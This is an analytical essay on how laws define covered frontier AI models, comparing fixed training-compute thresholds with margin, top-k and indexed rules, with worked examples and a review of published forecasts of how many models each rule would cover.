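# Defining frontier AI models relative to the state of the art: margin and top-k rules compared with absolute thresholds

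## Covered models, compute thresholds and limited supervisory capacity

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. Frontier models can write software, reason through long problems and run agents that operate other programs. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven models in May 2026, all less than a year old, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

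The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models, and all four determine which models are covered, meaning subject to the law's duties, mainly by whether the computation used in training passes a fixed amount, called an absolute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more models pass the threshold each year, and the supervisor's workload grows without anyone having decided that it should. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the legal category should stay limited to the relatively small group of models that warrant exceptional regulation. One way to do that is to define the frontier by relative position, covering the models close to the leading one, or the top few in a ranking, whatever their absolute size.

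### What happens once a model is covered

Frontier AI laws address rare and very large harms. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Help with building a biological weapon and a model's escape from its developer's control would both qualify. The state laws use much the same concept.

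Once a model is covered, its developer must write documents that the supervisor then has to read. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the duties in California, New York and Illinois with those in a June 2026 federal draft that led to the House bill. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out the dangers they test for, the level of danger at which they act, and how they protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). They must also publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially changed model. They must report critical safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other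 two states.

European rules require more testing. A developer whose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents (summarised in Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

The House bill would assign this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, receive incident reports, keep a register of developers and license the private bodies that check the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and the Secretary would have to justify an order if the developer asked for a hearing.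 That would be hard for an official who had only skimmed the developer's own report.

Some of this work grows with the number of companies and some with the number of models. Each developer has one framework, one registration and one audit a year. Each model needs its own transparency report and evaluations, which are repeated after a substantial change. Ten more covered models from the same three companies would therefore add a great deal of per-model work but little per-developer work.

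The definition of a covered model determines how many models are covered, and it may also determine whether a duty has any force. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes this point about a framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Its centrepiece is a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a release, though, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If CAISI had too few staff for the number of models, some would be released unexamined even though their developers had complied.

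### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Heim and Koessler give an example using the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. One chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. To reach the European threshold of 10^25, a developer would need some 53,000 of these chips for a week. The American threshold of 10^26 takes ten times as much computation, or roughly 10,000 chips for a year. Real training runs need more chips or more time because the chips run below their rated speed.

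Because the quantities are so large, people in the field compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, because 3.2 times 3.2 is roughly ten. The two legal thresholds are one order of magnitude apart. This gap is smaller than it sounds, because Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes around 20 months.

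Although the worry is about what models can do, laws count training operations mainly because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data. The developer then knows in advance whether the law will apply, whereas a capability test has to wait until there is a model to test. The count is also inexpensive, and an outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing the developer's secrets.

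Training compute also tracks capability, within limits. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A developer who trains with less compute to avoid the threshold will therefore generally get a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms.

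Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They want supervisors to use it as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and then to use evaluations to decide which safeguards each model needs. They think direct estimates of risk or capability would be better proxies, but come too late and cost too much to serve as the filter. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the present thresholds. Two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of a threshold for several reasons. Better training methods get the same ability out of less compute. Developers can also derive a small model from a large one, for instance by distillation, which trains the small model on the large one's outputs. The small model then inherits much of the large one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing after training, when they answer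 a question.

A compute threshold also needs a rule for which training compute counts. Training usually begins with one very large run, called pre-training, followed by smaller rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from feedback on its answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total in 2024 and downstream developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep the total up to date. Yet they cite estimates that this later work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Drafters have mostly preferred to count everything. A recital in the EU Act refers to the cumulative total, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

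### The thresholds now in law or proposed

The figure of 10^26 comes from the Biden administration's executive order of October 2023, which has since been revoked. Maldonado notes that no model on the market had reached it at the time. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. State legislators later adopted the figure. The table shows the situation at the start of December 2026, with the dates for the states taken from Tam, in *United States*.

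| Law or bill | Training compute | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption of systemic risk | None on revenue; the developer may rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate models below the number | In force since August 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Strictest duties only for developers with $500 million or more in revenue | In effect since January 2026 |
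| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | As in California, since amendments of March 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | As in California | Enacted; annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 text | More than 10^26 | Large tier: revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending. Very large tier: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both over 36 months | Bill, under revision |

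The last row may soon be out of date. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, and in September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the text and might go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that her office had released a revised summary on 19 November but no full text.

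American drafters have largely settled on a compute threshold of 10^26. A Utah bill that failed this year paired it with the same $500 million revenue test, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. New York started with a floor of $100 million in compute costs and explicit coverage of distilled models, but dropped both to match California.

The money tests apply to the developer and are used in addition to the compute test for models. Under the House bill, every company that trains a model above 10^26 must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Companies in the large tier must also meet the framework and registration requirements and undergo a yearly audit, and those in the very large tier must also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The money tests spare small firms the heaviest duties, but they do little to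 limit the number of models under supervision, because the companies that train the most models above the threshold are likely to pass the money tests too.

The House bill requires both high revenue and high spending for its upper tiers, so a laboratory that has spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill to members of Congress, and the framework behind it would cover that laboratory. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that a developer of very large models qualifies under the framework with either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

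### The capacity argument

A hypothetical example illustrates the case for holding the number of covered models steady. Suppose an agency has ten evaluators, who provide 120 person-months of work a year. A full evaluation takes eight person-months, so the agency can complete 15 a year. In the first year, the law covers 15 models, each due for one evaluation, so the agency can evaluate them all.

A few years later the threshold is the same and 30 models lie above it. The agency can give each model four months instead of eight, evaluate 15 in full and leave the other 15 alone, or ask the legislature for ten more evaluators. At 60 models, it can give each two months, leave 45 unevaluated, or expand its staff to 40, if it can find 30 more people with the right skills who will work for a government salary. The agency can mix these remedies but cannot avoid all of them. The example is hypothetical,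 but the number of models above a fixed threshold is expected to grow. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Pre-release evaluation happens once per model, so the agency's evaluation workload depends on how many models become covered each year. Incident reports and periodic reviews apply to every model covered at the time. Under an absolute threshold, that total keeps growing even if the number of newly covered models stays the same each year, because models don't lose coverage when they fall behind the state of the art.

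A supervisor can also leave testing to others. The American state laws already leave most of it to the developers, and Illinois and the House bill bring in private auditors. But this shifts the shortage from supervisors to assessors. Khan points out that a body of certified assessors does not yet exist, and that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Her suggestion depends on the number staying near five, because the government's capacity to assess laboratories is also limited.

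A legislature could raise the threshold from time to time. Heim and Koessler give the rising cost of oversight as one reason to do so. They also give a reason to lower it, which is that more efficient training lets a given amount of compute produce a more dangerous model. Whoever revises the threshold has to weigh both reasons each time, and the supervisor's workload gradually grows between revisions.

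A definition based on a model's position relative to others is meant to make that adjustment automatic. Under a margin rule, the law covers every model within a set distance of the leading one, for example those trained with at least a tenth of its compute. When the leader's compute grows, the threshold rises and older models drop out. The number of covered models stays steady only if the rest of the field keeps about the same spread behind the leader. Under a top-k rule, the law covers the k highest-ranked models, so with k set at 15, the imaginary agency would have 15 covered models this year and 15 in 2030. Both rules assume that a supervisor can safely leave out the models they exclude.

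To work as law, a rule that holds the number steady must also be predictable, resist gaming and give legal certainty. Developers commit money to a training run long before it ends, and they need to know at that point whether the finished model will be covered, even though this depends partly on what competitors build. A company that can change the ranking or the leading model, by delaying a release or keeping its largest model unannounced, might shift the line for itself or a rival. The developer, the regulator and a court must also all reach the same answer about a particular model on a particular day. The House bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a lot of money could depend on that answer.

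## How margin, top-k and indexed definitions work

The idea of a legal threshold that moves is as old as the compute threshold. In July 2023, three months before the American executive order, Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested 10^26 FLOP as one possible test for covering a model, but expected risky models to fall below this threshold as algorithms improved. They proposed lowering it by a formula based on new models' scores on standard tests, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

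A falling threshold covers more models each year. Proposals for a rising threshold respond to the capacity problem instead. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that the law could automatically tie the threshold to the training compute of the model that used the most, or set it one order of magnitude below that amount. They added that regulators should still be able to change the formula as they learn which models are risky. In 2025, Kumar and Manning took up the idea, called it a "frontier-connected threshold" and forecast how many models it would cover. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (November 2026) notes that linking thresholds to the largest training runs may keep the number of regulated models manageable.

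Other writers would have officials adjust the cutoff. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, would have initially set it at the compute of the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, and had government and industry review it regularly. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems. Maldonado, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it. She would let CAISI choose the metric and the distance from the frontier.

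*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the language model developer Cohere, recommends "dynamic" thresholds that cover the models in the upper percentiles of regularly updated benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do). The primer is based on an essay by Hooker, who headed Cohere's research arm. In that essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called compute thresholds shortsighted in their present form.

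### The rules as formulas

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a value, such as 10^26 FLOP. With an absolute threshold, the value is set in the statute. With a relative definition, the quantity is the same but the value is calculated from other models. In the table, C is the training compute of the model being classified, and C_max is the training compute of the reference model, usually the largest one at the time.

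| Rule | Covers a model if | What the drafter chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | C > T | T, a fixed number |
| Margin rule | C ≥ C_max ÷ 10^m | m, the margin in orders of magnitude |
| Top-k rule | rank by C ≤ k | k, the number of places |
| Indexed threshold | C ≥ T_n, where T_n = C_max ÷ 10^m on the latest reset date | m, and the time between resets |

With m set at 1, or one order of magnitude, a margin rule covers every model that used at least a tenth of the leader's compute. With m at 0.5 the fraction is about a third, and with m at 0 the rule covers only the leader. Heim and Koessler's three tiers of models help in choosing m. In 2024 they placed the models "at the frontier" between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, with one tier an order of magnitude above and another an order of magnitude below. Setting m at 1 roughly covers the middle tier and anything larger. Setting it at 2 would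 add the lowest tier. They considered including that tier very cautious and a burden on regulators who wanted to check companies' claims.

An indexed threshold uses the same arithmetic as a margin rule, but the supervisor does the calculation only on the reset date. Between resets, it behaves like an absolute threshold. The supervisor could also index to something other than the leader. Setting T_n at the compute of the tenth-largest model, for example, would make the threshold a top-10 rule on the day of the reset.

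### A worked example

Suppose ten models, A to J, took 50, 40, 30, 20, 12, 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1 units of compute to train, where one unit is 10^25 FLOP. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is then 10 units.

The absolute threshold covers five models, A to E, and a top-5 rule also covers five. A margin of one order of magnitude sets the cutoff at 5 units, a tenth of Model A's compute, and covers seven. Then a company releases a new model trained with 180 units, or 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

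| Rule | Covered before | Covered after |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold of 10^26 | 5 (A to E) | 6 (the new model, A to E) |
| Margin of one order of magnitude | 7 (A to G) | 5 (the new model, A to D) |
| Top-5 | 5 (A to E) | 5 (the new model, A to D) |
| Indexed threshold, same margin | 7 (A to G) | 8 (the new model, A to G) until the reset, then 5 |

Under the margin rule, the threshold rises from 5 to 18, and models E, F and G drop out, even though the models and their users are the same. If one of them could help to build a weapon before, it still can. The top-5 rule drops only E, to make room for the new model.

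The margin count fell because the new model was far ahead of the rest. Suppose instead that three companies had each released a model of 45 units, just behind Model A. The margin rule's line would have stayed at 5, and the rule would have covered ten models instead of seven. The absolute threshold would have covered eight. The top-5 rule would still have covered five, but C would have dropped out even though it used 60% as much compute as the leader.

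Of these rules, then, only top-k fixes the number of models covered. A margin rule covers every model within a set distance of the leader, so the count depends on how closely developers cluster behind it. The count varies more when the margin is narrow. With a margin of half an order of magnitude, the rule covers four of the original ten models, but after the 180-unit release it covers only the new one.

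Cohere's percentile rule resembles top-k but covers a fixed share of models rather than a fixed number. The top half of ten models is five. If ten hobbyists each add a small model to the list, the top half becomes ten, even though the frontier has not changed. A percentile rule must therefore define which models to rank, and a supervisor could change which models are covered by changing the list of ranked models.

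The falling threshold of Anderljung and colleagues moves in the opposite direction to the margin rule's. In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a research note written during the negotiations on the EU Act, Bas cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of language performance every 5 to 13 months. One such halving would lower a 10^26 threshold to 5 units in the example, and the rule would cover seven of the original models instead of five, so a single threshold cannot hold both capability and workload constant.

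Anderljung and colleagues also considered a relative rule that would cover only models likely to exceed the most capable model that evaluators have shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Suppose that evaluators have cleared Model D, and that compute is a fair guide to capability. The rule then covers A, B and C, plus the 180-unit release once it comes out. If evaluators later clear B, only two of the four remain covered. Because the threshold depends on evaluation results rather than on what competitors build, a model leaves coverage for a reason connected with its own safety. Anderljung and colleagues concede that it is difficult to predict whether an untested model will outperform a cleared one. A better algorithm or dataset can make the smaller of two models more capable, and the details needed for the prediction are often trade secrets.

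### Compute, capability or time

Under an absolute compute threshold, a developer needs to know only how much compute its own model used. A margin rule also requires the leader's figure, and a top-k rule requires the figures for every model near kth place. Those figures are often estimates. Heim and Koessler found that in July 2024 only one model available in the EU was officially reported to have used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, while outsiders had only estimates for others, including GPT-4. Under a margin rule, an error in the leader's figure moves the threshold. If Model A had taken 100 units instead of 50, the one-order margin would have put the threshold at 10 and excluded F and G from the start.

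A compute ranking also puts different kinds of model on the same list. Cohere observes that code and biology models have typically used less compute than general language models. A top-10 list by compute could therefore fill up with language models and leave out a small biology model that a supervisor has good reason to examine. Cohere would sort its benchmarks by modality, the kind of data a model handles, so each kind would have its own frontier. This makes the comparison fairer, but five top-10 lists would cover 50 models rather than 10.

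Capability scores come closer to measuring what the law is about. A margin rule based on a capability index covers a model if its score is within d points of the top score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, and counts a model as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier release. In that paper, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scores 161 and its Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scores 145. If a law had set the margin at 15 points, it would have stopped covering Opus 4.5 when Anthropic published the results for Mythos on 7 April 2026, 19 weeks after Opus 4.5 was released.

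It would have dropped out by one point, and the choice of benchmarks can change a score by more than that. Anthropic calculated its scores from a different selection of benchmarks than Epoch did, and warned that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. A legal index would need one body to run the same tests on every model, including models whose developers would rather not submit them. Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for gains in algorithmic efficiency, but advise against using it in regulation for now because researchers have no agreed way to measure it.

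A drafter can also state the margin as a length of time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The paper compares this with the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

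When a margin is defined as a delay, its width depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, a little faster than Heim and Koessler's fourfold. If compute is the proxy for performance, "a year behind" then means at least 1/4.6 of the leader's compute. In the example, the line would be at about 11 units and cover A to E. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the line would be at 25 units and cover only three of them. Unlike a margin below today's leader, the Forum's version isn't affected by a surprise release until the new model has been in wide use for a year, so a developer could work out today which models it will have to beat next autumn.

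### Models or developers

Developers sell models in several sizes and update them often, so a ranking depends on what counts as one model. If each version is ranked separately, a single company could fill most of a top-5 list with variants of one product. Ranking each family as one entry prevents this, but the law then has to define a family, which is awkward when a developer distils a small model from a large one and then trains the small model further. Ranking developers instead of models avoids both problems.

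*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating developers, partly because training compute is becoming harder to define. Developers generate artificial training data with other models, restart failed runs from a saved copy, and may one day sell models that keep learning in use. Lawmakers would have to decide whether each of these operations counts toward the total, and two states could decide differently. Under a margin rule, a dispute about the leading model's compute would affect every model measured against it, whereas under an absolute threshold it would affect only that model.

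Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to models that a compute threshold can miss. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason before it answers, and the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They think o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. Some risks have little to do with any single model. For example, a company may fail to guard a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

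Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do. That is plausible, but $1 billion is still an absolute threshold, and more companies will exceed it if AI budgets keep growing. A relative version could cover the five biggest spenders, or every developer that spends at least a tenth as much as the biggest. Like the sample clause, it could miss a company that reaches the frontier with a cheap and effective method.

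In the ten-model example, the set of covered developers changes much less than the set of covered models. Suppose Red made models A, C and F, Blue made B and E, Green made D, G and H, and Grey made the last two. If the law judges each company by its largest model, a margin of one order of magnitude covers Red, Blue and Green. When Red releases the 180-unit model, the threshold rises to 18 units, but the same three companies remain covered because Blue still has B and Green still has D. When the rule applied to individual models, that release cut the number covered from seven to five.

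But those three companies made eight of the original ten models, and the release brings their total to nine. If covering a developer means evaluating all its models, the supervisor has more work than under any of the model rules in the example. So a cap on developers suits duties that apply to a company as a whole, such as a safety framework or a yearly audit. For evaluations, the law would still need a second rule to select models within each company. For some benchmarks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares a model only with earlier releases from the same company, which is a starting point for such a rule.

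### Which models set the line

Any relative rule needs a list of the models that count toward the comparison. This list can differ from the set of models the rule covers. A law could use a foreign model as its reference without having authority over the company that made it, and it could cover a secret model without letting that model raise the threshold for others.

Suppose the 180-unit model comes from a foreign company that does no business in the jurisdiction. If the law counts that model, the line rises to 18 and the supervisor keeps only A to D, losing three domestic models and gaining none. If the law ignores foreign models, the line stays at 5 and the supervisor keeps all seven, but the "frontier" is now a national one, so two countries with identical statutes could cover different models.

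Unreleased models complicate the choice of reference model, because a developer can use a model internally for months before selling it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. If such a model sets the cutoff, competitors cannot calculate where they stand, because they may not know that it exists. The supervisor would have to publish the cutoff without revealing whose model set it. If models count only after release, everyone can see the reference model, but the cutoff lags behind the technology. The law would then need a separate provision to supervise models that are still secret.

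If the law counts only models in service, retiring the largest one can lower the line. As long as the largest model stays on the list, C_max never goes down, and a model that has dropped out of coverage stays out. Suppose the company withdraws its 180-unit model after a year. If no other model has overtaken A by then, the line drops back to 5 and E, F and G are covered again, but their developers might have already dismissed their compliance staff. The simplest fix is to keep every past leader on the list permanently.

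### The date of the comparison

A training run takes months, and the frontier can move during that time. Suppose Blue starts training Model E in January, when A leads and the line is at 5. Red releases its 180-unit model in May, and Blue finishes in July, when the line is at 18. The law covers E if it compares models at the start of training, but not if it compares them at release.

Comparison at the start of training suits a law whose duties apply during development, but it relies on a planned figure. Developers plan this figure carefully, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, but a run can stop early or continue past it. Comparison at release uses the new model's final numbers, but by then the developer has made most of the decisions that the law might have influenced.

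Among the proposals for a compute margin, only Kumar and Manning's outlines how the rule might work over time, using a three-month window. A drafter could, for example, compare a new model with the largest run of the past three months, or keep each cutoff fixed for three months. If the frontier grows 4.6-fold a year, it grows about 1.5-fold in three months, so a cutoff fixed for that long would not fall far behind the trend. However, a single release can depart from the trend, as the 180-unit model did when it was 3.6 times as large as the previous leader.

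The choice of window affects both how current the threshold is and how much notice developers get. A threshold that moves with every release stays current, but developers cannot plan around it. With yearly resets, developers know the threshold for up to a year, but by December the supervisor may be working with one that is several-fold too low. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators check at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs updating. They do not say that it should change each time. Regular resets are attractive partly as a legal remedy for uncertainty.

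### How long a model stays covered

Under a margin rule, the growth of the frontier determines how long a model stays covered. At 4.6-fold a year, the compute used in the largest training run grows by about 0.66 orders of magnitude a year. A model that leads at release therefore falls an order of magnitude behind after 1 ÷ 0.66 years, or about 18 months, which is the longest any model stays covered if growth keeps to the trend. A model released with half the leader's compute stays covered for about 13 months, and one with a fifth for less than six.

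If new models are spread evenly across the margin, measured in orders of magnitude, they stay covered for half the maximum time on average, or nine months. The number of models covered at any moment is then the number newly covered each year multiplied by the average stay in years. With 20 newly covered models a year, the supervisor has 20 × 0.75 = 15 at any moment. In 2024, Belfield described an industry of five to ten large companies, each able to make one or two frontier training runs a year, which puts 20 at the upper end of the implied range.

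With the same number of releases, the number of models within the margin changes with the frontier's growth rate. If the frontier grew only twofold a year, the average model's stay within the margin would lengthen to about 20 months, and the number of models there would rise to 33. Kumar and Manning expect a fairly stable count under a margin of one order of magnitude, which depends on releases keeping pace with the frontier's growth. Under an absolute threshold, 20 new models a year add up to 60 after three years, minus any that developers withdraw.

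Drafters can also set separate rules for entry and exit. A law could apply the margin test once, at release, and keep the duties in force for as long as anyone uses the model. That would protect the public from abrupt exits such as those of E, F and G, but the number of covered models would grow every year, as it does under an absolute threshold. A fixed term is a compromise. With 20 entries a year and a two-year term, the number levels off at 40. Bas suggests a gradual exit, in which supervisors give models lower priority as they fall further behind the state of the art, without abandoning them. Periodic reviews might then end for a model that has dropped out, while the duty to report incidents continues. Supervisors would still have to read incident reports about hundreds of old models, but that takes far less work than evaluating each one.

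A top-k rule limits how many models are covered at once, but not how many enter the list over a year. The imaginary agency with ten evaluators could complete 15 full evaluations a year, but a top-15 rule may require more, because each new model that enters the list needs an evaluation and pushes another model out. If 20 models enter during the year, the agency has 20 evaluations to do. If 40 enter, it has 40, and the average model stays on the list for four and a half months. The rule matches the agency's capacity only when each place changes hands about once a year.

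To keep its intake constant, the agency would need another kind of rule, such as one that covers the 15 largest models released each calendar year. It would then have exactly 15 evaluations to do, but it could not be sure which models qualified until December, when most of the 15 would already be in use.

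## Forecasts of how many models each definition would cover

An agency that can complete 15 evaluations a year needs to forecast how many models will become covered each year. Two such forecasts were published in spring 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would exceed fixed thresholds by 2028 and how many would come within a set margin of the leader. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extended the count for fixed thresholds to 2030. In both forecasts, fixed thresholds cover far more models each year. Their evidence that a margin rule would hold the number steady is weaker than it first appears.

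### From total compute to a list of models

Kumar and Manning forecast how much compute the world will use to train released models, then divide that total into models of different sizes. They do not try to predict which companies will release which models.

The forecast was fitted to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's Notable Models database, which includes models that are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important. The forecast leaves out 2024 because that year's entries looked incomplete.

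Kumar and Manning first project the total compute used for all AI work, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute in the database and Romeo Dean's forecast of 3.4-fold annual growth for AI work as a whole, which is based on chip production and efficiency. They give Dean's figure three times as much weight and acknowledge that this choice is subjective. They then assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to answering users' requests, running experiments and other work.

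Kumar and Manning next estimate the size of each year's largest model as a share of all the training compute used that year. That share was 46% for GPT-3 in 2020, 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022, and about 10% for the largest model of 2024. For each future year, the forecast draws a share at random between 5% and 50%. Low values are more likely than high ones, with a median of about 16%, because Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scales.

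The remaining compute goes to smaller models. In the historical data, each group of models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. Kumar and Manning write this as A = m^k, where m is a model's size as a fraction of the largest model's, and A is the fraction of all training compute spent on models of that size or smaller. If k is 1, models below a tenth of the largest model's size receive 10% of the compute, and models within one order of magnitude of the largest receive the other 90%. The next order of magnitude down receives 9%, and the one below that 0.9%. The forecast draws k at random between 0.9 and 1.1.

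Finally, a program picks models at random within each size band until it has used up the band's compute, and counts them. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times, each time drawing new random values for the growth rate, the leader's share and k. The table gives the median count across those runs, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Definition | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
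| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year-end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year-end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year-end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude, new that year | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within 1 order of magnitude, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
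| Within 1.5 orders of magnitude, new that year | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

The first three rows are running totals and the last three count new models per year, so they are not directly comparable. Subtracting each year's median from the next shows that the American threshold of 10^26 would cover roughly 7 new models in 2025, then 17, 23 and 34 in the following years. A margin of one order of magnitude would have covered twice as many new models as the American threshold in 2025, about the same number in 2026, and less than half as many in 2028. Adopting the margin rule would therefore not have reduced a supervisor's workload until 2027.

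Raising the fixed threshold tenfold also delays growth in the number of covered models by about two years. The median total above 10^27 at the end of 2028 is 27 models, close to the 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026.

If the margin is one order of magnitude and the leader's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the average model stays covered for about ten months. With 15 new models a year, about 12 would be covered at any moment, which is a plausible number to supervise. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

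### Why the median stays flat

Kumar and Manning don't derive the flat median, but a short calculation from their assumptions reproduces it. Call the year's total training compute T and the leader's share of it s, so that the leader uses sT. The models within one order of magnitude of the leader share about 0.9T. If their average size is r times the leader's, each uses rsT on average, and the number of them is

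0.9T ÷ (rsT) = 0.9 ÷ (s × r).

Total training compute, T, cancels out of the count of models near the leader. If T grows tenfold and the leader keeps its share, the leader and its rivals all become ten times larger, so the count stays the same.

The value of r depends on how the program spreads models within a band, which the paper doesn't specify. If the spread is even on a logarithmic scale, the number of models with 10% to 32% of the leader's compute equals the number with 32% to 100%, and r is about 0.39. With s at its median of 0.158, the formula gives 0.9 ÷ (0.158 × 0.39), or about 15 models. With s at its 5th and 95th percentiles, roughly 7% and 37%, it gives 34 and 6. These results are close to the published medians and intervals. The same calculation gives 7 models for the half-order margin and 22 for the margin of one and a half orders, which also match. An even spread on an ordinary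 scale would give only 10 models within one order of magnitude, so the program probably uses a logarithmic scale.

The forecast is flat because Kumar and Manning draw s from the same distribution every year. The lack of an obvious trend in s could justify this, but the data cover very few years. They favour low values because more developers are reaching the frontier, which would also be a reason to expect s to keep falling. However, they shift the distribution only once, in 2025, and then hold it fixed. If s fell to 10%, the formula would give 23 models a year, and at 5% it would give 46. If the industry consolidated and s rose to 30%, it would give about 8.

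Their figures for 2024 illustrate the effect. They set the largest model of that year at GPT-4o's estimated training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than the 5 × 10^25 they give for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023. Total compute still grew in 2024, and the median number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest was 31, about twice the figure for any later year.

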